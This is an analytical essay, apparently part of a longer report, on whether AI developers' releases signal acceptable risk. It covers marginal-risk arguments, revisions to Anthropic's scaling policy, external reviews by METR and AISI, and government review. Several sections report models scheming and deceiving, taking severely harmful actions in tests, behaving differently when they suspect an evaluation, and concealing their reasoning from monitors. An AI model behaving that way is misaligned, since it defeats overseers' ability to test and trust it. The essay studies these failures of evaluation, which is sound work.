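The medical cases lacked much of this protection. A hip implant can take years to fail, and any one surgeon sees too few failures to recognise a pattern. It took national registries in Australia and Britain, which track how long each type of implant lasts, to expose the ASR XL. The United States had no comparable national system. A sepsis alarm's failures are even harder to notice. If the alarm stays silent and the patient dies, the death looks like any other death from sepsis, and the hospital has no reason to suspect the software unless someone goes back through the records.

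## Does going ahead show that an AI developer judged the risk acceptable?

Several AI developers have published policies that allow them, in some circumstances, to go ahead with a model because rivals would create much of the same danger anyway. An aircraft maker can't use a similar argument to get a dangerous design certified. When a developer with such a policy releases a model, an onlooker can conclude that it preferred releasing the model to holding it back, but the developer may still have thought the danger too high.

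### Total risk and added risk

*Absolute risk* is the whole danger that a model, or the industry, poses. *Marginal risk* is the part that one model adds to what already exists. It often makes sense to consider marginal risk. For example, withholding a model's explanation protects nobody if any university library offers the same one. But unlike a library's contents, which stay much the same whatever AI companies do, rival models keep improving. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the company's own systems' risks are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Such an argument depends heavily on whether the other systems' risks really are unavoidable.

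Suppose two companies are each ready to release a model. Either release alone would create a 2% chance of a catastrophe, and both together would create a 2.2% chance. Each company expects the other to release, so it correctly calculates that its own model adds only 0.2 percentage points. Both release, and the world faces a 2.2% risk. The two companies' estimates add up to only 0.4 points, leaving 1.8 points that neither counted, though they could have avoided the whole risk if both had held back.

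Small additions also compound when each company measures from the level the last one left. If five releases in a row each add 10% to the existing risk, the total rises by about 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). After eight releases it has more than doubled, though every company can truthfully say that it made things only slightly worse. By contrast, the third release would break a limit set at 25% above the original level. Some real releases may reduce risk, for example by spreading better safeguards, but a test of marginal risk alone can't stop the total from climbing.

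### How Anthropic's promise changed

From 2023, Anthropic said it would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, still called this a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Taken at face value, the promise meant that if Anthropic went ahead, it believed the absolute risk was acceptable, which is the first step of the inference.

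Anthropic's promise to pause had an escape clause from the first version, according to Williams and Freund. The clause originally covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in the second version. In February 2026 the company dropped the promise and turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

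| | September 2023 | October 2024 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic lacks the safeguards it considers necessary | It pauses | It pauses | It must delay only in certain scenarios, which depend on competitors |
| Exception because of rivals | Extreme emergencies | A rival is about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards | No longer needed |
| Regular published assessment of overall risk | Not required | Not required | Every three to six months |

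Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. The change concerns stronger safeguards for future models, such as security good enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, where each party's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

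This argument is only as strong as the prediction that other developers would carry on. A pause by a leading developer might prompt rivals or governments to act, and Williams and Freund think it could have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. Every developer can also make the same argument about its rivals. If they all go ahead for this reason, their predictions come true, but partly because they acted on them.

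### When must Anthropic still wait for its rivals?

Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, appears to be the latest. Its Appendix A lists three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them can require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could take over AI research or dramatically speed it up.

The first commitment requires Anthropic to delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second requires Anthropic to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. That delay lasts until Anthropic's safeguards at least match theirs. The third requires Anthropic to try to match a rival's better safeguard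 at comparable cost, which does not necessarily require a delay.

These commitments do not cover what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. One careless company releases Anthropic from its commitment to match the others, and its commitment to wait while in the lead may rarely apply either. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that frontier companies in the United States "are rarely more than a few months apart". However, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026).

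### Can a company call the risk too high and carry on?

Under its current policy, Anthropic may proceed even if it finds that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, based partly on how much risk it would add itself. Its risk report must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and one other officer normally decide, but if this marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must both approve the report.

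Anthropic has therefore described in advance a situation in which going ahead would not mean that it found the total risk acceptable. An onlooker would have to read Anthropic's report to learn whether that situation applied. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues mostly in absolute terms about misaligned models, claiming for example that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The next section covers the quality of the evidence for such claims.

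Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Under its policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and outside review of its risk reports, but not to stopping.

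### Was it better to keep the promise or to drop it?

Karnofsky (2026), who helped devise the original approach, explains one of its purposes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If a company declares that it can't safely train a certain kind of model without certain safeguards, its staff have a strong reason to get those safeguards ready. Anthropic now relies on published safety goals to create that pressure, but says they are not hard commitments. Missing a goal would embarrass the company, whereas under the old policy a missing safeguard could have halted its main business.

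Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old policy's severity also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A strict stopping rule can therefore make staff less likely to record bad findings. Suppose a company examines every risk, and a strict rule raises from 50% to 90% the chance that a recorded bad finding stops a project. If the rule also makes staff so reluctant that they record 40% of bad findings instead of 80%, the checks stop 36% of unacceptable projects, down from 40%.

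Critics have reason to be suspicious of the rewrite's timing. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an existing threshold for automating AI research, but that a crossing was getting harder to rule out confidently. Crossing it would have required the company to make a case that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one and dropped the requirement. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the model's sabotage risk without waiting for it to cross the earlier threshold.

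The November announcement fits Anthropic's explanation better. Meeting the threshold did not trigger an automatic pause, and the company declared it met before it thought any released model had met it. This is only one case, though, and the announcement appeared in a securities filing, where hiding bad news can bring lawsuits.

Williams and Freund, who had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, first reacted negatively to the rewrite but later came to think it better to admit the constraints than to keep a promise the company wouldn't honour. They also note that some people lost trust in the company because it had let them believe the promise was binding. Before 2026, many people probably drew more reassurance from each Anthropic release than the policy justified. They have less reason to be reassured under the new policy, but it is less misleading.

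### What have other developers reserved the right to do?

OpenAI added its own clause on competitors when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk landscape had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

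The last of these promises limits how far safeguards can decline, since a company that keeps it can never become the least careful. But the least careful company still determines how far the others may lower their safeguards, and it is easy to be more protective than a rival that has none. The check on overall risk has the compounding problem described above, because the rival's release has already raised the baseline OpenAI would measure from. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

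Other companies gave themselves similar latitude in 2025. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that whether it adopted the measures described there might depend on whether others did the same. Meta's framework placed a model in its highest risk category only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under that test, a dangerous model no longer belongs in the highest category once something equally dangerous is available elsewhere.

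Through these clauses, four of the largest developers have told the public that their standards may depend on what others do. The clauses don't show that any of these companies has lowered its safeguards because of a rival.

### Developers do sometimes hold back

These companies do sometimes pause or delay training. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face breach in July had forced the company to pause its model training. In November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to make its models harder to steal and to improve their alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Nothing in Appendix A obviously required it.

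Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 further employees from building models to safety and security work, and that it might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. This is evidence that Anthropic's stopping condition has some effect on its decisions. The evidence would be stronger if the delay had clearly hurt the company, but its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution threatened its survival. However, the rise may have had other causes, and a six-week delay may still set the company back considerably in a close race.

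In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Under this rule, a developer that thinks the present risk is large, but that hard work could reduce it, has no reason to stop.

### What odds do the executives give?

Executives' own estimates are the most direct evidence on whether developers that go ahead think the danger is small.

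| Executive | Date | What they said about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| Elon Musk, xAI | October 2024 | 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad" |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | June 2025 | No figure. Called the underlying risk "pretty high", but was optimistic that people would act to prevent disaster |
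| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | No figure. Above zero and probably not negligible |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" |

Altman gave no figure either, but in May 2023 he, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The executives' estimates were mostly offhand answers to interviewers about outcomes that nobody had defined precisely, and all are more than a year old. Not all executives agree, and Yann LeCun's estimate is far lower.

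Amodei now objects to treating the danger as a fixed probability. He argues that it depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and that the right choices could make the danger very small. So a figure of 25% may reflect a lot of pessimism about other companies and governments.

Anthropic's releases are a poor guide to how worried Amodei is. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 about two months later. The release didn't contradict what he wrote, since he was asking for slower progress rather than a halt.

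### Private gain and shared loss

An executive could measure the risk perfectly and still accept more of it than the public would. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A company of that size might consider a release that would add $50 billion to its value and bring another $50 billion of benefits to everyone else, but carry a 1% chance of a disaster costing $20 trillion.

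The shareholders can lose at most the $1.5 trillion their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $15 billion, well below their gain. Society's expected loss is $200 billion, against benefits of $100 billion. The company and the public could disagree about whether to go ahead even if they agreed on every figure. The shared-standard condition therefore fails here, even though no one has made an error or been dishonest.

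Legal liability narrows the gap, but a company can't pay out more than it has. The gap also narrows as the imagined catastrophe gets worse. If it would kill everyone, the shareholders and executives would die too, and no profit would make up for that.

### Would they endanger their own families?

Many people find this last point decisive. The leaders and staff of AI companies live in the same world as everyone else, many have children, and they know the technology better than almost anyone. If they thought it might well kill their families, the argument goes, they would stop. This argument is much stronger for extinction than for lesser disasters, because money and advance warning might protect them from those. Hardly anyone would knowingly trade their children's lives for company shares, so pure cynicism is also an implausible explanation for going ahead.

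But stopping protects someone's family only if it lowers the risk, and an engineer who expects rivals to carry on may think resigning would barely change it. Staff at the companies do express such fears while continuing to work. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared a coming explosion in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down". The open letter on pacing AI development had 1,224 signatures in the version quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its signatories ask the US government to help develop the means to slow automated AI research, but they don't promise to stop their own work.

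A chief executive has more influence than an engineer. But a chief executive who fears for their children and thinks rivals are less careful has a reason to build faster, as in benevolent preemption. So a leader who thinks AI is nearly harmless and one who thinks it is very dangerous in others' hands may both go ahead, and an onlooker can't tell from their conduct which of them is in charge. Going ahead is mainly evidence that the leader doesn't believe it makes their own family much less safe.

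Leaders' families also stand to gain. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within a decade. Someone with that hope may reasonably accept a danger that people who expect less from AI, or have more years to lose, would refuse.

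Sincere people can also talk themselves into believing what suits them. In an experiment published in 1995, the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues asked pairs of people to negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same evidence and could earn money by correctly predicting what a judge would award. When participants knew which side they would represent before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they found out afterwards. Knowing their side apparently changed how they read the evidence, despite the reward for accuracy. Laboratory stakes are tiny, though, and people might think harder when their lives depend on the answer.

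People who stake their own lives on a judgment can still be fatally wrong. Stockton Rush, who ran the submersible company OceanGate, dismissed warnings about his vessel *Titan* from outside experts and one of his own senior staff. He and the four other people aboard died when it imploded in June 2023. Rush's willingness to dive was excellent evidence that he believed in the design, but no evidence that the hull would hold. This one case can't show how often such mistakes happen.

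### Does staying at the frontier make everyone safer?

Developers can answer that they go ahead because doing so reduces the danger. In Amodei's version, the "race to the top", a careful company at the frontier shows that safeguards are practical, publishes its methods and attracts talented people, which pushes competitors to copy it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He also argues that if careful developers in democracies held back, authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

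The spread of safety frameworks across the industry gives this account some support. But Amodei concedes that leading the field also speeds it up, and that a company that isn't in front can still drive a race to the top, though less powerfully. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses these concessions to argue that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for capabilities as well as one for safety, which is a bad trade-off if even the safest company's methods are woefully inadequate. By late November, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed a statement criticising the company's risk-taking.

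Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, so the company's record can't settle the disagreement. Amodei bases his claim about recruits on his own experience, and he has an obvious interest in it. Mowshowitz's conclusion depends on how hard it is to align very capable AI, which is also unknown.

Suppose Amodei is right, and a careful developer at the frontier lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 18%. The developer should then go ahead, its staff can work there with a clear conscience, and the public is better off. But the public still faces an 18% chance of catastrophe, which hardly anyone would call acceptable if they had a safer alternative. Whether they have one depends on what governments and the other developers would do, and one company's decision to go ahead is very little evidence of that.

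## What do AI developers check before release, and what do outside reviewers find?

Developers may release models they think are dangerous, so an outsider can learn more from the tests they ran than from the release itself. Even a long report, such as Anthropic's 186-page risk report from August 2026, is reassuring only if the tests covered the danger in question and would have revealed it.

### From capability tests to sign-off

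A frontier developer typically takes a model through five steps.

| Step | Question | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | What could the model do? | Help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automating AI research |
| Safeguard tests | Do filters and refusals stop misuse? | Dangerous requests, attempts to trick the model |
| Alignment assessment | Does the model deceive, sabotage or overstep its instructions? | Loss of control |
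| Internal sign-off | Do the results justify a release? | Whatever the tests found |
| Publication | What do outsiders get to read? | A system card, which describes one model's tests, and sometimes a wider risk report |

Alignment assessments are the least developed of these tests. They have to establish what a model would do if it had the opportunity, which UK AISI calls a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what the model can do.

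Some dangers arise before a model's release, because staff often use it inside the company first. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but long tasks on networked computers are hard to test in a day. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after this review, while staff were using the model under monitoring.

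Developers also cover different risks in different documents. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, although he understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability and publishes the results in system cards, but an onlooker can't treat the low ratings in the risk report as evidence about cyberattacks.

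### When "tested" means "could not rule it out"

Two well-known cases fit Bengio and colleagues' finding that companies released models in 2025 without ruling out a danger. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any earlier model. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous, but it could not clearly rule out the danger as it had for every previous model. In one trial that involved planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. In August OpenAI took similar precautions with GPT-5, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

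The safety of a model released on these terms depends on its safeguards, which can fail unnoticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which are automated filters for dangerous material. The company then retroactively raised its rating for the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". Anyone who had used the earlier rating was therefore relying on incomplete filtering.

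Tests also become less useful for ruling out abilities as models improve, because only a failure can show a model's limits. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model did too well for METR to put an upper bound on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results matched earlier trends. That may well be right, but a judgment based on trends would be least reliable if a model suddenly broke the trend.

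### What do safety frameworks commit companies to check?

Stelling and colleagues' scores show both how much the frameworks have in common and which parts of the process are weakest. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind every score.

| Part of the process | Median company | A company with the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
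| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Detection depends mostly on analysis and evaluation, where even a company that adopted every competitor's best practice would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the industry may still be developing the methods it needs. For governance, by contrast, companies can borrow methods from other industries, and some already do. Yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. When nobody inside a company has the job of challenging a release, a worrying result is less likely to stop it.

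The scores date from December 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. They also measure whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and compare a young industry with ones that have managed risk for decades. But companies did similarly poorly on the AI Safety Index, a broader scorecard that grades their conduct as well as their policies. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+ overall, or above a D on its plans for preventing an existential catastrophe.

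### A right answer from a weak check

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to a public audit of a developer's reasoning. In May 2026 METR published a review of one section of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, for example by speeding up AI development.

Most of Anthropic's tests for this danger had already become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was nearly zero.

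METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several other problems:

- Five of the 16 employees at first gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, which METR thought could bias the results towards low risk. METR saw only summaries of these conversations but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.
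- Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.
- The survey's wording may have nudged people towards low answers. One heading asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.
- People judge AI's effect on their own work poorly. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them 19% slower.

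METR also found a gap in the argument. Even if a model can't fully replace researchers, progress could become dangerously fast if the model did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early proxy for other fields without arguing that dangerous automation would appear there first.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Unpublished information from Anthropic also helped, but METR did not consider it sufficient.

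METR thought Anthropic's conclusion was correct, but Anthropic's published check was not enough to establish it. This matters for the next model because even a run of correct verdicts doesn't show that a check can detect danger. If 95 of every 100 models are harmless in some respect, a reviewer who always concludes that the risk is low will be right 95 times and miss all five dangerous models. Some of METR's evidence also came from the months after the release, so Anthropic could not have used it when deciding to release the model.

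Two months earlier, METR had given a similarly mixed review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough. The assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, and the model may have behaved better because it recognised it was being tested.

### An early warning that may have come late

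METR had much better access for its next review of Anthropic's case on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic would meet the threshold if AI progress was twice as fast as the highest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI's contribution was plausibly the cause. METR's central estimate was that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but took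 no part in the project, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met it.

The reviewers were therefore ahead of the company's public position, which suggests that outsiders with good access can notice things a company has not yet acknowledged. But readers can't fully check the reviewers' work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

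### How much can outside evaluators see?

"Independent testing" can mean anything from a few days of asking a model questions to months of examining a company's records. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they receive | When it might be enough |
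|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Examine the model's internals fully and retrain it | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

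Evaluators are less likely to miss a danger when they have more access to the model. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers may mistake a refusal, or a deliberately poor performance, for a lack of ability. Reading the model's written reasoning can help the evaluator tell these apart, and retraining the model can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't. Evaluators also need time to fix faulty tests and design new ones. In 2025, Anthropic gave AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

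METR (2026) had ten business days to review Claude Mythos 5.1. It could question the model and read its reasoning, which counts as AL1 access. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of staff. For GPT-5, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). This information is valuable, but much of it comes from the company under review, so the check is only partly independent.

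METR's checks were limited, though an onlooker may also take its involvement as approval. METR (2026) wrote that its work on Claude Opus 5.5 had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds and had not assessed the model's alignment. METR worked unpaid and drafted the summary itself, but Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off on it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe METR's October review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report as relatively lightweight and based solely on that report (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

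Companies can also refuse access altogether. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI had tested earlier Claude models, so without that news report an onlooker might have assumed it had tested this one too.

Developers have reason to be cautious, because evaluators with deep access could leak trade secrets or learn how to get around safeguards, and supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these risks with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms.

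### What did the alignment tests miss?

Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of the misconduct in the Irregular incidents because it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted limits. The audits tested for misbehaviour, but not under the conditions that brought it out.

Anthropic then built such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The company now runs tests like this before release, but says other gaps probably remain.

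Better scenarios may not be enough if models recognise them as tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's stricter measure counts a case only if signs inside the model connect its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models.

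Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the scenarios it takes to be real, but never when it suspects a test. If evaluators run 100 scenarios and the model never suspects a test, they have a 99% chance of seeing misbehaviour at least once. If it suspects a test in 43 scenarios, the chance is still 95%. If it suspects a test in 96, only four scenarios could reveal misbehaviour, and the chance drops to 19% (1 − 0.95⁴).

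Real models don't hide their misbehaviour so consistently. In Anthropic's new test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so a model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse than it would in real use. Awareness of testing could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect for Mythos 5.2, which leaves readers unsure how far to discount a good result.

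Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for believing that its real targets were simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when it comes from a model that suspects it is being tested, and developers rely on good behaviour when they decide to go ahead with a release.

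Evaluators may also be losing one of their best ways to notice such suspicions. AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

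### Have checks changed or delayed a release?

Despite these weaknesses, tests have affected several releases. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use inside Anthropic. Anthropic retrained the model before release, reported that this had largely fixed the problem, and published Apollo's advice in the system card. Someone who saw only the release would not have known that an outside reviewer had found a serious problem.

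That summer OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and modify, to run more safety tests. Its staff trained a version to be better at biology and hacking to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. They concluded that even this version did not reach OpenAI's threshold for high risk, and the company released the original model in August. The extra testing was especially worthwhile because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

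Anthropic's decision to offer Mythos Preview only to selected organisations probably cost it more. It limited access because of the model's hacking ability, and gave these organisations the model so that they could secure their software. UK AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was significantly better than earlier ones at simulated cyberattacks with many steps. Two months later, Anthropic released the next model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners.

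These cases show that worrying findings do reach the people who decide on releases, and that those people sometimes give something up to act on them. In each case, though, the developer went ahead by retraining the model, testing it further or restricting who could use it. None shows what a developer would do about a danger it couldn't fix. Companies may have shelved models after bad results without telling anyone, in which case the public record understates how often their checks work.

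## What do governments, investors and insurers add by going along?

When tests reveal a danger, developers usually fix or restrict the model and carry on, so an onlooker may seek reassurance from outsiders who could have stopped the company. Governments let companies sell the models, investors fund their development, and insurers cover the firms that use them. Each decision is evidence about a danger only if the people who made it examined that danger, could have found it, and could have refused.

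### A US review with unpublished rules

In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order on the most advanced AI models. The Brennan Center (2026), a US policy institute, says the order aims to oversee cybersecurity risks, so a review under it may not cover biological weapons or loss of control. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Just Security, a legal website, points out that the order invokes no law that would let officials license models.

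But on June 12 the administration forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and the models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In the meantime, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

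The administration finished its framework for these reviews by an August 1 deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would use them, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. Officials declined to produce them despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials had found 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework, and withheld every page.

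The government can evidently say no, but the public doesn't know which dangers it tests for, how well it tests, or what result would lead it to refuse, so even its refusals are hard to interpret. Anthropic's models came back 19 days after their withdrawal in June, and an onlooker can't tell whether the company had fixed a danger, officials had found less danger than they feared, or the two sides had struck a deal. The administration had also been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over military uses of its models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in that dispute, although an appeals court later upheld the government's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. The withdrawal may therefore be weak evidence of how dangerous the models were.

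### What can an approval show if its grounds are secret?

A government that keeps its test results secret may still know more than the public does. Some of the secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer systems would help attackers. So a lack of published results doesn't show that the testing was poor or never took place.

But an approval is informative only if the government would probably have refused a dangerous model. The observer from earlier starts with a 20% probability that a project's risk is unacceptable and expects 95% of acceptable projects to go ahead. If the government's review is rigorous and stops 80% of unacceptable models, its approval lowers that probability to 5%. If the review is a formality that passes acceptable and unacceptable models at the same rate, the probability stays at 20%. If the observer thinks the two kinds of review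 are equally likely, the probability should fall to about 13%. If the observer thinks there is only a 20% chance that the review was rigorous, it should fall to about 17%.

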